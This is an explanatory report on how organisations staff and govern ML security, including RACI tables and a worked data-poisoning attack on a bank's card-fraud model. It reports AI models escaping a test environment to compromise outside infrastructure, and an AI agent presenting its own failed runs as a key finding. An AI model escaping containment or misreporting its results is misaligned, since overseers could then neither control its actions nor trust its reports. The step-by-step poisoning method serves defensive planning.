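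Lawyers can disagree about which incidents must be reported. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI told the European regulators. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that similar ones in future may not be. A company that waits for certainty could miss the deadline, so it should choose beforehand who will decide whether to report when the law is unclear.

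### Paperwork, delay and the cost of asking late

Critics complain that this work slows releases and produces documents instead of security. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and bought time. In the preamble to the amendments, the European Union admits that the burden of compliance has been "heavier than expected", but it blames late standards and slow preparations by national authorities and does not say that the duties are too strict.

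Some official advice looks like paperwork. AESIA suggests that a system could show a confirmation window each time somebody opens it, to make sure they have read the security instructions. Most people would soon click without reading, so the company would have thousands of confirmations and be no safer. The recruitment company's controls could become equally useless if staff filed the monthly list of suspicious applications without looking at it. The auditor should therefore test controls as well as check that their records exist.

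The complaint about delay is strongest for models that are retrained often, but few releases of these models raise a new legal question. A lawyer can approve the retraining process once and review it again when the team adds a data source, changes supplier, starts using a new kind of personal data or gives the system a new purpose. If that happens six times a year and each review takes two days, the reviews take 12 working days a year. Reviewing every weekly release would take 104 and make weekly retraining almost pointless. The compliance officer's controls cover the other releases, and software can run most of those controls.

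Few figures exist on how many incidents legal review prevents, so nobody can say with confidence whether it pays for itself overall. The case for early advice is clearest for work that a lawyer cannot do later. After an attack, it is too late to negotiate access to the supplier's logs, authorise the test that would have found the flaw, or keep records that the company has already deleted. A team that has used data without permission may have to retrain the model without it. Disputes over who pays for the damage and arguments with a regulator over a fine can usually wait until after the incident. A small company with little money for lawyers should therefore spend it first on data rights, supplier contracts, permission for tests and a one-page list of reporting deadlines.

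## Who does, decides and is consulted: a worked example

A list of reporting deadlines does not help if the lawyer, the compliance officer and the head of security each expect one of the others to send the notice. Many organisations settle such questions with a RACI matrix, a table with a row for each task and a column for each role. The letters in the cells mean:

- **R**, responsible: does the work
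- **A**, accountable: makes the final decision and answers for the result
- **C**, consulted: gives advice before the decision
- **I**, informed: hears about the decision afterwards

The main rule is that each task has exactly one accountable person. Several people can share the work, and the accountable person can be one of them. But if two people are accountable, each may wait for the other to act, and nobody can settle a disagreement between them. The choice between consulting a colleague (C) and only informing them (I) matters most in an emergency, because consultation can improve a decision but also delays it.

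### The Cloud Security Alliance's tables

Huang and Huang (2024), in *AI Organizational Responsibilities*, a white paper for the Cloud Security Alliance, applied RACI to 35 tasks: 5 in data security, 24 in model security and 6 in vulnerability management. Seven of them give a fair idea of the whole:

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that data is authentic | Data management team | Chief data officer | Legal and compliance | Security team |
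| Controlling access to data | Security teams | Chief information security officer | Data governance, data custodians, IT | Operational teams |
| Testing models against attacks | AI/ML testing team | Head of AI/ML development | Security analysts | AI/ML development team |
| Approving a model for use | Project management team | Chief AI officer | Business unit leaders | All AI stakeholders |
| Monitoring models | AI operations team | Head of AI operations | Quality assurance | Business analysts |
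| Rolling back a model | Deployment team | Head of AI operations or chief technology officer | IT support | Business stakeholders |
| Scanning for vulnerabilities | Security operations team | Chief information security officer | AI/ML teams | IT management |

The chief information security officer is accountable for 12 of the 35 tasks, including five of the six in vulnerability management. This arrangement works well for servers and passwords but less well for models. For example, the IT operations team repairs vulnerabilities and only consults the AI developers, which works better for a missing patch than for a poisoned model.

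The tables also break the main rule of one accountable person per task. Five tasks, including rollback, list two alternative accountable officers, and a sixth lists a whole board. The security team is told about data authenticity only afterwards, when the model may already have learned from false data, and it has no role in rollback. None of the 35 tasks involves a domain expert.

Huang and Huang say their roles are for reference only. They advise companies to list the responsibilities first, then match roles to them, then find teams to fill the roles.

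### A matrix for a card-fraud model

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide which card payments to block, and retrains it every Monday on customers' disputes. If the bank upholds a dispute, the payment enters the training data as fraud. If the customer recognises the payment and withdraws the dispute, the payment enters at once as legitimate. Payments that nobody disputes enter as legitimate after 30 days.

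The product owner is the manager who answers for the fraud service's results, including stolen money and wrongly blocked customers. The matrix adds S to the usual four letters to mark someone who may stop a release.

| Task | Data engineer | Data scientist | ML engineer | Security engineer | Fraud analyst | Compliance officer | Product owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | C | C | C | A, R | C | I | C |
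| Data approval | R | C | I | C | A | – | I |
| Training | C | A | R | – | C | – | I |
| Adversarial test | – | R | I | A | C | I | I |
| Release | I | C | R | C, S | C, S | I | A |
| Monitoring | C | C | A, R | I | R | – | I |
| Rollback | I | I | A, R | C | C | I | I |
| Incident report | C | C | C | R | C | A, R | I |

### The cells people would dispute

**Data approval.** The data engineer does most of this work, but the fraud analyst is accountable for it because the analyst is better placed to judge whether a valid record is a lie. A withdrawn dispute can be both, like a false "not spam" label. Each week, the data engineer sends the analyst a short list of what has changed since the week before, so that the analyst doesn't approve the data without reviewing it.

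**Adversarial test.** Huang and Huang make the head of AI development accountable for testing models against attacks, but that person has a reason to want the models to pass. The Federal Reserve warns about such conflicts of interest between model developers and validators. At this bank, the security engineer is accountable. A data scientist runs the attacks because few security engineers could, but it must be one who did not train that version of the model.

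The fraud analyst shares monitoring with the ML engineer because automatic monitoring can miss some fraud. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), monitoring without labels can detect only changes in the incoming data. It can therefore miss a familiar type of payment becoming fraudulent. Because labels also arrive late, somebody has to read the first disputes as they come in. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the delay at several days for card fraud, and says that payment companies commonly evaluate fraud models over 120 days or more.

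The product owner decides whether to release a model, because the decision means weighing fraud losses against the annoyance of blocked customers. But a product owner with a target to meet may want to release too soon, so the security engineer and the fraud analyst can each stop a release alone. The stop lasts until the person who ordered it lifts it or the chief risk officer overrules it in writing.

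Stopping a release should be easier than approving one, because last week's version stays in service and a delay usually costs less than a bad release. Suppose a week's delay lets through $20,000 of extra fraud and a bad release would let through $400,000. A stop is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a bad release is above 5 per cent. The old version gets steadily worse, so repeated stops cost more, and the chief risk officer reviews any second stop in a row.

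The compliance officer approved the retraining process as a whole, so they have no power to stop each weekly release, but they must approve any new data source. This bank's release software already blocks any version that fails the data scientist's tests, so giving the data scientist the power to stop a release would add little, though they might reasonably ask for it.

A new wave of fraud will sometimes make the product owner want to skip a test. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent need can justify using a model before validation, with extra controls such as limits on its use. The bank could run the old version alongside the untested one and block any payment that either one flags. The untested version could then block too many payments, but it could not let through anything that the old one would have caught.

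**Rollback.** The ML engineer on duty can order a rollback without asking the product owner, because a rollback is easy to reverse and waiting for a manager at two in the morning can be expensive. The product owner can fairly object that an older version may miss new kinds of fraud and block more genuine payments, and can decide the next day whether to keep it.

Before rolling back to an older version, the ML engineer must call the security engineer, who saves the evidence, and the fraud analyst, who knows what the older version will miss. If neither answers within 15 minutes, the ML engineer goes ahead. To limit the damage a dishonest ML engineer could do, the software offers only versions the bank has already approved and logs each rollback where the engineer cannot edit it.

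Automatic retraining is no substitute because it would use the same poisoned disputes. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats automatic retraining as a separate response to drift.

**Incident report.** The compliance officer decides whether to report the incident, even if the product owner would prefer to wait. The officer needs formal authority to do this. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) cites earlier research in which the job often fell to informal "compliance champions" with few resources and no official power.

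### One attack, in time order

Fraudsters want the model to approve small payments to newly opened online ticket shops. They set up 12 such shops, open 400 accounts at the bank and buy tickets from themselves. Over four weeks, each account disputes five of these payments and then withdraws the disputes. This puts 2,000 false examples into the training data, or 500 a week.

Real customers withdraw about 1,500 disputes a week, so the data engineer's list shows a rise of a third. The security engineer checks a sample of the accounts and finds valid identity documents. The fraud analyst knows that summer festival tickets have just gone on sale, and approves the data. On the fourth Monday, the new version passes its adversarial test, which does not include ticket shops, and the product owner releases it.

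At noon on Tuesday, the fraudsters start charging stolen cards, making 1,000 attempts a day at $90 each. The new version passes 80 per cent of them, or $72,000 a day. A version from before the attack would have passed 10 per cent, or $9,000. The monitoring software raises no alarm, because the attempts make up only 0.05 per cent of the bank's two million daily payments.

At ten on Thursday morning, the fraud analyst notices 40 new disputes over payments to ticket shops. The model had scored nearly all of these payments as safe.

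The data scientist confirms the cause by running the 40 payments through the version from five weeks earlier, which blocks 36 of them. By half past eleven, the team knows that retraining caused the problem, though it could still be an accidental fault in the data.

The ML engineer can decide to restore the older version of the model without knowing whether it was an attack. The security engineer first copies the logs and the current model. The ML engineer then stops automatic retraining and restores the older version at noon. By then, the fraudsters have taken $144,000, which is $126,000 more than they would have taken with the older version running.

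In the afternoon, the data engineer traces the fault to the withdrawn disputes and lists the accounts behind them. The security engineer finds that most of these accounts share nine devices, which shows that it was an attack, and freezes the accounts. The fraud analyst adds a temporary rule requiring customers to confirm any payment to a ticket shop less than 60 days old.

The compliance officer, who has followed events since the rollback, decides with a lawyer whether the bank must tell its regulators. If it must, the officer sends the first notice before the deadline.

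The older version blocks 1,500 more genuine payments a day than the poisoned one did, so the product owner wants a replacement soon. The data engineer removes the false examples, and the fraud analyst approves the rest. The data scientist checks the retrained model, the security engineer adds ticket shops to the adversarial test, and the product owner releases the new version the following Tuesday.

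The outcome would have been different without any one of them:

| Missing role | What probably happens |
|---|---|
| Fraud analyst | The bank notices 12 days later, in its monthly loss figures, after losing another $756,000. |
| Data scientist | The team takes the thefts for a new fashion in fraud and blocks the 12 shops. The fraudsters open 12 more. |
| ML engineer | Nobody can safely restore the older version. By Monday the bank has lost another $252,000, and the scheduled retraining then repeats the fault. |
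| Data engineer | Nobody can separate the 2,000 false examples from 6,000 genuine withdrawn disputes, so the team discards all 8,000. |
| Security engineer | The 400 accounts stay open and supply more false examples, and nobody saves the evidence. |
| Compliance officer | The engineers repair the model, but the bank may miss a reporting deadline. |
| Product owner | Nobody weighs the blocked customers against the fraud, so the older version stays in service too long or the new one comes out too early. |

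These figures are invented, but Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated a similar attack in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), adding artificial frauds to real payments from two bank datasets. The attacker slipped frauds past the model, which later learned from them as legitimate payments and let larger frauds through. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge of the system, the bank detected the attack 55 to 91 per cent of the time. Detection often came too late, since the attacks could last a couple of months and the average theft ranged from €41,995 to €388,342.

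Paladini and colleagues assumed that attackers cannot tamper with the labels, because the bank assigns them. The bank in the example lost that protection when it accepted a withdrawn dispute as proof that a payment was genuine. It could restore some of the protection by treating a payment with a withdrawn dispute like any other and waiting 30 days, although patient fraudsters would also wait that long.

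The defence trains the model on artificial frauds made by altering genuine payments. Against attackers with limited knowledge, it sometimes stopped the attack completely and otherwise cut the average theft by 32 to 96 per cent. But it also increased false alarms by 13 to 83 per cent, depending on the model. The product owner has to decide whether to accept that trade-off, which the data scientist can measure.

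### Where collaboration breaks down in practice

Real teams often leave parts of such a matrix empty. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), the best-known early study, draws on interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations. Disagreements about training data were the most common problem. The people who built a model were usually not the ones who collected or understood its data, and other teams sometimes changed the data without telling the model builders. One practitioner who received data with thousands of features per row said, "I just cannot track 10,000 features."

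Often nobody was responsible for testing the finished product. Several model teams thought their job ended when they delivered an accurate model, and several product teams had no plan for testing the whole system with the model in it. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how their systems performed in use, and few had decided in advance who would evaluate a live model. Even where a product or operations team collected such data, the model team could not always see it. Without that access, the bank's data scientist could not examine the 40 disputed payments.

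Nahar and colleagues spoke to few managers and no dedicated data specialists, and in several organisations they heard from only one side. Their study did not focus on security. It is now five years old, and monitoring tools have improved since, so the figure of 11 in 28 is probably out of date.

Responsibilities remain unclear in at least one company despite those tools. For *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at a global semiconductor company and identified 16 problems, of which unclear roles and duties was the most frequently mentioned. The company moves people between projects as needed and has no central ML team, which makes it hard to see who is responsible for what. One participant also complained that no single person had technical oversight of work with outside partners.

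The remedies that participants proposed are a reason not to expect too much of a RACI matrix. Regular meetings were the most popular, seven participants recommended talking directly at an early stage, and only four suggested defining roles more clearly. One participant described a job that the team had expected to take 100 hours but that took about two after the departments talked. Two others said that colleagues ignored existing documentation, which could happen to a RACI matrix too.

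Employers seem to have recognised the problem. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) examined machine-learning job advertisements. Among those that asked for collaboration, 60.3 per cent called for the ability to work across functions, and 28.2 per cent mentioned teamwork. The advertisements don't show whether these employers' teams work well together.

None of these studies compared teams with and without a RACI matrix, so the argument for having one rests on the gaps it could fill. The matrix is more likely to work if software enforces it. *MLOPS02-BP01 Establish ML roles and responsibilities*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends matching people's access rights to their roles and recording who makes the key decisions. At the bank, the release tool would accept approval only from the product owner and give the security engineer and the fraud analyst a stop button. The team could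 then use its meetings to rehearse an attack like the one above and correct the cells that cause arguments.

### When the bank buys the model

When a supplier provides the model, how much the matrix changes depends on what the bank buys. Huang and Huang describe three arrangements. With *software as a service*, the supplier runs nearly everything and the bank only adjusts the settings. With *platform as a service*, the supplier manages the core technology, while the bank handles its training data and can adjust the model. With *infrastructure as a service*, the bank rents computers and manages the model, the data and their security itself, so the original matrix barely changes.

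Software as a service changes it most. Suppose the supplier trains one fraud model on disputes from 50 banks and returns a score for each payment. The supplier now does much of the work, but each task still needs one accountable person inside the bank. The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate bought models too, or have somebody else do so. The tasks would divide roughly like this:

| Task | Supplier | Bank | Accountable at the bank |
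|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Explains who can influence the training data | Adds the supplier and the connection to it | Security engineer |
| Data approval | Checks the pooled disputes | Checks the disputes it sends | Fraud analyst |
| Training | Trains the model | Judges whether the model suits its customers | Data scientist |
| Adversarial test | Shares its results and permits outside tests | Attacks the service with invented payments | Security engineer |
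| Release | Offers each new version in advance | Tries it alongside the old one, then accepts or refuses it | Product owner |
| Monitoring | Watches the service | Compares the scores with its own disputes | ML engineer |
| Rollback | Keeps older versions ready and switches on request | Orders the switch, or falls back on its own rules | ML engineer |
| Incident report | Alerts the bank | Reports to its regulators | Compliance officer |

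The release and rollback rows depend on the contract. If the supplier updates all 50 banks at once, neither the product owner nor anyone else at the bank can refuse a version. If the supplier deletes old versions, the ML engineer has nothing to restore. A bank that cannot get better terms should keep a simple set of its own rules, such as a limit on payments to new shops, that the ML engineer can switch on within minutes.

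Bargaining power makes a large difference here. One company in Nahar and colleagues' study hired four outside data scientists to build a quality-control model for its factory, and it clearly had more power than they did. A medium-sized bank that buys a standard product from a large supplier will usually have much less influence.

The same attack would also be harder to investigate. The fraudsters could open their 400 accounts at another bank and poison the shared model from there. The fraud analyst would still notice the disputes on Thursday morning, but the data scientist could not compare versions without the supplier's help, and the data engineer would find nothing wrong in the bank's own records. Only the supplier could trace the false examples. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier research, calls this an "accountability horizon", meaning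 that responsibility becomes unclear and people cannot see decisions made further up the chain.

An audit certificate from the supplier may not fill the gap. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) call for independent assessments at least once a year, but each provider's assessment covers only the parts it is responsible for. The auditor might check how the supplier trains the model without asking how 50 banks decide that a withdrawn dispute is genuine. Before signing, the fraud analyst should ask the supplier how much one bank's disputes can change the scores at another, and who at the supplier can remove those disputes on a Thursday morning.

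## How many people are needed and where they sit

The bank's fraud model involves seven roles, but few of them are full-time jobs. The fraud analyst also investigates thefts, and the compliance officer also looks after many other systems. Whoever plans the work has to decide which department each role belongs to, estimate how many hours each role takes, and find people with the right skills.

### Central team, champions or centre of excellence

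A *central AI security team* is a handful of full-time specialists who examine the models of every ML team in the company. This works best when there are many models and few people who understand attacks on them. A specialist who has seen fraudsters poison a spam filter through customer feedback will recognise the same weakness in a card-fraud model. The team reports to the head of security, so an ML manager with a deadline cannot overrule it. When it fails, it is usually because it works too separately from the ML teams. If the specialists first see a model when somebody asks to release it, their findings may come too late to change much, as often happened to the red teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed.

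A *security champion* is a member of a development team who has security training and is the team's first contact for security questions. In an ML team, this might be a data scientist who spends half a day a week on the role. At best, the champion hears a colleague suggest retraining on customers' ratings and can ask who controls the ratings before anyone writes code. But champions usually put their main job first when time is short, and the manager who sets their deadlines also writes their appraisal. A champion therefore needs protected hours for security work and permission to go straight to the head of security, and should not be the only person who can stop their own team's release.

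A *centre of excellence*, the subject of OWASP's guide, coordinates people who keep their jobs in other departments. It suits a company where several departments are buying or building ML systems at once, because each would otherwise write its own supplier contract and customer data rules. It can easily end up publishing guidance that nobody has to follow, and it cannot order a rollback overnight. It should agree on the rules and leave individual decisions to the people named in the RACI matrix.

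The best staffing data come from ordinary software. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), now run by Black Duck, is a regular study of how companies organise software security. The *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) counted about 3,600 members of central software security groups and 7,500 champions, who together supported about 270,000 developers at 130 firms. That is one specialist for every 75 developers and one champion for every 36. An early round of the study, published by InformIT, found a similar ratio for specialists, with security groups at 26 firms averaging 1.13 per cent of the size of the development group.

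Black Duck's January 2025 edition reports 11,100 "security professionals" for 270,000 developers, or one for every 24. The 2023 edition gives the same total as the sum of specialists and champions, so the ratio is easy to misread as covering specialists alone. A manager who used it as a target for specialists would hire about three times as many as the firms in the 2023 study had.

Even the correct ratio is a weak guide for an ML team. The firms chose to take part, and the study records what they do without testing whether it works. They are also large, averaging about 2,000 developers each in the latest edition, BSIMM16, which covers 111 organisations and 223,700 developers according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck Releases BSIMM16 on AI and Compliance Shifts in AppSec*. Only one firm in the early round had fewer than 100 developers. A ratio to developers also doesn't account for how many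 models a company runs and how often it retrains them, which probably matter more.

Of the 121 firms in Black Duck's 2025 datasheet, *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, 67 had a security champions programme. Synopsys, which used to run the study, reported that firms with champions scored 25 per cent higher on average. The score counts security activities, including running a champions programme, so having a programme accounts for a small part of the difference. Much of the rest could be due to larger budgets, because a firm that can spare developers' time for security can probably afford other activities too.

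A fall in headcount would also be hard to interpret. If a company adopted DevSecOps and then managed with far fewer security specialists, nobody could tell without a controlled comparison whether the reason was better organisation, automation or a decision to accept more risk.

Companies can mix these arrangements. *Exploring the Shift*, a paper on software security teams, describes some security groups in one central department and others spread across engineering and elsewhere. Some also have champions in the development teams. For a company with a dozen models and three ML teams, a reasonable start seems to be one or two specialists in total, plus a champion in each team. The specialists should probably join the existing security group. Black Duck finds that leading organisations in BSIMM16 fold AI into the security programme they already have. A separate AI team would still depend on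 the existing security group for access control and server security, where many of the AI-related breaches in IBM's data began.

### Estimating the workload

A better estimate starts from the models. All the figures in this example are invented, and a company should replace them with its own:

hours per year = (models × retrainings per year × hours per review) + (new models × hours per new model)

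Suppose a company runs 12 models, retrains each once a month and spends 6 hours reviewing each new version. The reviews take 12 × 12 × 6 = 864 hours a year. The company also builds four new models a year, and each needs 80 hours for a threat model, supplier checks and an attack test, which adds 320 hours. The total is 1,184 hours a year. If an employee has about 1,200 hours a year left after holidays, meetings and training, the company needs one person for this work.

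It should not be one person, however, because the hours belong to several professions. They might divide like this:

| Role | Hours on retrained models | Hours on new models | Total | Share of a full-time job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | 288 | 80 | 368 | 31% |
| Data engineer | 288 | 40 | 328 | 27% |
| Security engineer | 144 | 160 | 304 | 25% |
| Domain expert | 144 | 20 | 164 | 14% |
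| Lawyer or compliance officer | – | 20 | 20 | 2% |

A company would do better to use a quarter of a security engineer's time and give the other employees explicit hours for the rest of this work than to hire one AI security specialist to do all of it. The specialist would be approving data they do not understand. Champions can supply some of the employee hours. A champion who gets a tenth of a 1,700-hour working year has 170 hours, enough to review two models monthly, since each model takes 72 hours a year.

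Retraining frequency affects headcount most. If the company retrains weekly, the reviews take 12 × 52 × 6 = 3,744 hours a year. With the new models, the total is 4,064 hours, or 3.4 people. Few managers would pay for that many, so the reviews would get shorter until they were no longer useful.

Automated checks can prevent this. Software can compare each new version with the last one, look for sudden changes in the labels and rerun a fixed set of attacks. Suppose a person then spends half an hour reading the results, gives a full six-hour review only to the versions that the software flags, and the company spends 200 hours a year maintaining the checks:

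| Arrangement | Retrained models | New models | Maintaining checks | Total hours | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, reviewed by hand | 864 | 320 | – | 1,184 | 1.0 |
| Weekly, reviewed by hand | 3,744 | 320 | – | 4,064 | 3.4 |
| Weekly, software flags 1 version in 10 | 655 | 320 | 200 | 1,175 | 1.0 |
| Weekly, software flags 3 versions in 10 | 1,342 | 320 | 200 | 1,862 | 1.6 |

With good automated checks, weekly retraining takes about as much staff time as monthly retraining did with manual checks. The software saves 2,889 hours, but 687 fewer if it flags three times as many versions. A team that wants to save time should work on reducing false alarms first. It should also fully review a few unflagged versions, because a poisoned model that the software misses would otherwise get only half an hour of review.

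Annual totals don't show when reviews fall due. If all 12 models retrain on the first of the month, 72 hours of review fall due at once. One person with 26 review hours a week would need nearly three weeks to finish the last model. Spreading the retraining dates over the month avoids this backlog at no extra cost.

The estimate also leaves out emergencies. An attack like the one on the bank could occupy several people for a week. It doesn't cover nights and weekends either. A year has 8,760 hours, so keeping one person at work around the clock takes more than five employees who each work 1,700 hours a year. Very few companies could justify that for a dozen models. The rest can have their general security operations staff watch the alerts and call an ML engineer when one concerns a model.

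### Small organisations

A company of ten people cannot hire a specialist for every role, and it does not need to. It might arrange things like this:

| Work | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Preparing data, training and releasing models | Two ML practitioners |
| Securing the servers and responding first to incidents | A developer with security training |
| Judging odd data and harmful mistakes | The employee who deals most with customers |
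| Deciding on releases | The founder |
| Contracts and data protection | An outside lawyer and an outside data protection officer |
| Attack tests | A specialist firm, before launch and after big changes |
| Watching alerts at night | A monitoring service |

The data engineer, data scientist and ML engineer are the easiest roles to combine, because they need overlapping skills and each benefits from knowing the whole pipeline. The security engineer can also be the incident responder. At a company this size, that person probably writes ordinary code for most of the week.

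Red teaming is the easiest work to outsource. In the 2023 BSIMM data, 87.7 per cent of firms used outside penetration testers, although the firms surveyed were mostly large companies with their own security staff. An outsider who has attacked 50 chatbots may well find more in a week than an employee who has attacked one. The buyer should ask for the exact inputs and settings used in each attack so that its own staff can repeat it after the contract ends.

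Some knowledge is hard to get from outside the company. An outside analyst may know a lot about fraud but not that this company's customers always dispute a certain subscription in January. An employee also has to be able to restore an earlier model, because a contractor may take days to respond and will not know which version is clean. The company also has to make its own decisions. A lawyer can advise on whether to report an incident, but a named employee should decide and send the notice.

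Combining roles becomes dangerous when one person can make a mistake, or do something dishonest, and also hide it. Even a small company should keep these apart:

- training a version of a model, and testing that version
- changing the training data or its configuration, and approving the change
- wanting a release, and being the only person who can stop it
- operating a control, and auditing it

The two ML practitioners can manage the first two by checking each other's work. One trains the odd-numbered versions and tests the even-numbered ones, and the release software accepts only versions that both have signed. When one of them is on holiday, the old version stays in service. The founder of a ten-person company will nearly always want the release, so the developer with security training should be able to stop it. An outside auditor can cover the last pair, and might need only a few days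 a year, but should not come from the firm that designed the controls.

### The supply of skills

Large companies have trouble too, because few people know both security and machine learning. In the 2025 edition of an annual survey by ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, 41 per cent of respondents named AI as a skill their security team needed. It was the most common answer, followed by cloud security at 36 per cent. These figures appear in *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), slides from a webinar by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

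The study suggests that skills have become a bigger problem than headcount. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of respondents reporting a staff shortage fell from 68 to 63 per cent, while the share reporting critical or significant skills needs rose from 44 to 59 per cent. Hiring more general security staff would not meet those needs.

It is unclear how much of the 41 per cent concerns the security of ML systems, because "AI skills" could mean protecting a model from poisoning or using a chatbot to sort security alerts. A team may be short of people for one of these jobs and not the other.

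American universities have mostly chosen to teach the use of AI in ordinary security work rather than the protection of AI systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), which approves cybersecurity degrees and certificates, launched programmes of study in both subjects in 2025, AICyber for using AI in security work and SecureAI for protecting AI systems. The slides list 10 validated programmes in AICyber and 3 in SecureAI by July 2026, at 12 institutions, with Old Dominion University offering both. The low totals are unsurprising because the programmes were new. There may be fewer in SecureAI because it is harder to teach. Its core has six units, including advanced mathematics, deep learning and adversarial learning, while AICyber's core has three, two of which cover networks.

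Employers also have a new list of what such people should know. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025), released on 3 December, gives the AI Security area of its workforce framework 70 statements of knowledge and 20 of skill. Previously, the area had only a title and a description. NIST wrote 31 of the knowledge statements and 7 of the skill statements for this release and took the rest from its existing catalogue. By NIST's account, then, more than half of the subject was already available to people writing security courses and job descriptions.

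The list is more useful for finding gaps in a team than for writing a job advertisement. It describes an area of competence rather than a job, and it covers using AI securely as well as securing AI. Few candidates would meet all 90 statements. A manager could divide the statements among the people already on the team, then hire or train for any that nobody meets.

### Training security staff in ML, or ML staff in security

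A company that cannot hire people with both security and machine-learning skills has to train its existing staff. The SecureAI programme offers a rough way to compare the two routes. A student takes 14 units: three on security and computing basics, four on AI basics, the six core units and one option.

An experienced data scientist would already know nine of these 14 topics, such as machine-learning algorithms, deep learning and the mathematics, and would need to learn five: cybersecurity fundamentals, the components of IT systems, AI law and ethics, securing the AI lifecycle, and adversarial learning. An experienced security engineer would know four or five and need to learn nine or ten, including the hardest. By this count, training a data scientist to be an ML security specialist takes about half as much teaching as training a security engineer.

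But the units differ in size, and the count leaves out what people learn on the job. A security engineer has spent years thinking about what a dishonest person would do, and has handled incidents in which the first explanation was wrong. A course can explain this but can't provide the experience. Data scientists also have less reason to finish the training if, as Mink and colleagues found, nobody has made security part of their job.

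Data scientists and security engineers therefore need different courses, and neither group has to learn all of the other's profession. Data scientists should learn to attack and repair a model, load other people's files safely and save evidence before changing anything. Security engineers should learn how data reaches a model, why a retrained version can differ from the last one and what a test score doesn't measure. They can skip most of the mathematics as long as a data scientist runs the attacks. A sensible test at the end is to have a data scientist and a security engineer hold a threat-modelling session together and see whether they understand each other's questions.

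Some security staff still have much to learn about large language models. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people about these models. All worked in security operations centres, the units that watch for attacks and respond to them. One security engineer who used the models every day for various tasks admitted not really knowing "what they do in the background". A manager said that the centres lacked the expertise to adapt a model to their own needs.

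How companies teach security may matter as much as whom they teach. Black Duck reports that the more mature firms in BSIMM16 are moving from classroom courses to guidance that appears while people work. For example, a data scientist who tries to load a pickle file could see a warning that the file can run code, with a link to a safer format. This guidance reaches people who would never sign up for a course. It works less well for poisoning, because there is usually no suspicious action to trigger a warning.

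### AI agents as members of the team

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, now do some of this work. In ISC2's 2025 study, 28 per cent of respondents said their security team had integrated AI tools into its operations. These tools seem to have changed the work more than reduced it. In ISC2's 2026 survey, also in the slides from NIST, 63 per cent said they spent more time than a year earlier reviewing AI outputs, and 65 per cent spent more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations. Hands-on security work had hardly fallen overall, as 35 per cent spent less time on it and 32 per cent spent more.

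Thurner and colleagues interviewed people at 17 organisations, who mostly used language models for reading and writing. They used them to summarise reports about new threats, draft incident reports, explain logs from unfamiliar devices and train new staff. One centre had a model examine more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filter, and the analyst was pleasantly surprised by the result. Most interviewees would not let a model decide on its own whether an attack was under way, although one large company had automated part of its response to suspicious logins.

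Their main complaint was that the models lacked information about the organisation. One manager's model kept reporting the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft without the schedule to explain them. An ML team could expect the same false alarms from its weekly training job, which copies a lot of customer data to another server. Somebody has to give the agent the retraining calendar and keep it up to date.

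The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so what the participants thought models could not do may be out of date. Progress in finding software flaws has been very fast. In the final of a US government contest in 2025, the winning system found 43 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, according to its builders' paper, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). The seven finalists' accuracy scores, which fell when they submitted wrong patches or assessments, ranged from 43 to 95 per cent. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of skill in exploiting flaws.

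Fixing flaws has become slower than finding them. According to *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026), a newsletter that summarises a Washington Sun report, bank executives and the NSA privately told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. The account is second-hand but plausible, because if an agent finds ten times as many flaws and the same three engineers test the patches, they either fall behind or test less. A company that buys such an agent should also budget for engineers' time to test the patches.

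The best models still fall short of good employees on broader work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent of the standard on average, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The tasks were in research and communication, so the scores do not transfer directly to security.

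*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from Epoch's previous round that could easily happen in a security test. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent that made this mistake while attacking a mail assistant might report that the assistant had resisted 22 per cent of the attacks, when those attacks had never finished. A red teamer would find the error by reading some of the failed runs, but not from the agent's summary.

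How much checking an agent needs depends on whether its result can prove itself. If an agent claims that a certain input crashes a program, an engineer can run the input and see. If it claims that an alert is harmless, there is nothing to run, and somebody has to repeat part of the investigation. The tasks compare roughly like this:

| Task | What the agent does | What a person checks |
|---|---|---|
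| Finding flaws in code | Supplies an input that triggers the flaw, and a patch | That the input works, and that the patch breaks nothing on a test copy |
| Attacking a model | Writes and repeats thousands of attacks | The goals, a sample of the classifications and the failed runs |
| Reviewing a retrained model | Compares versions and drafts a report | The figures against the test logs, and any change in who supplied the data |
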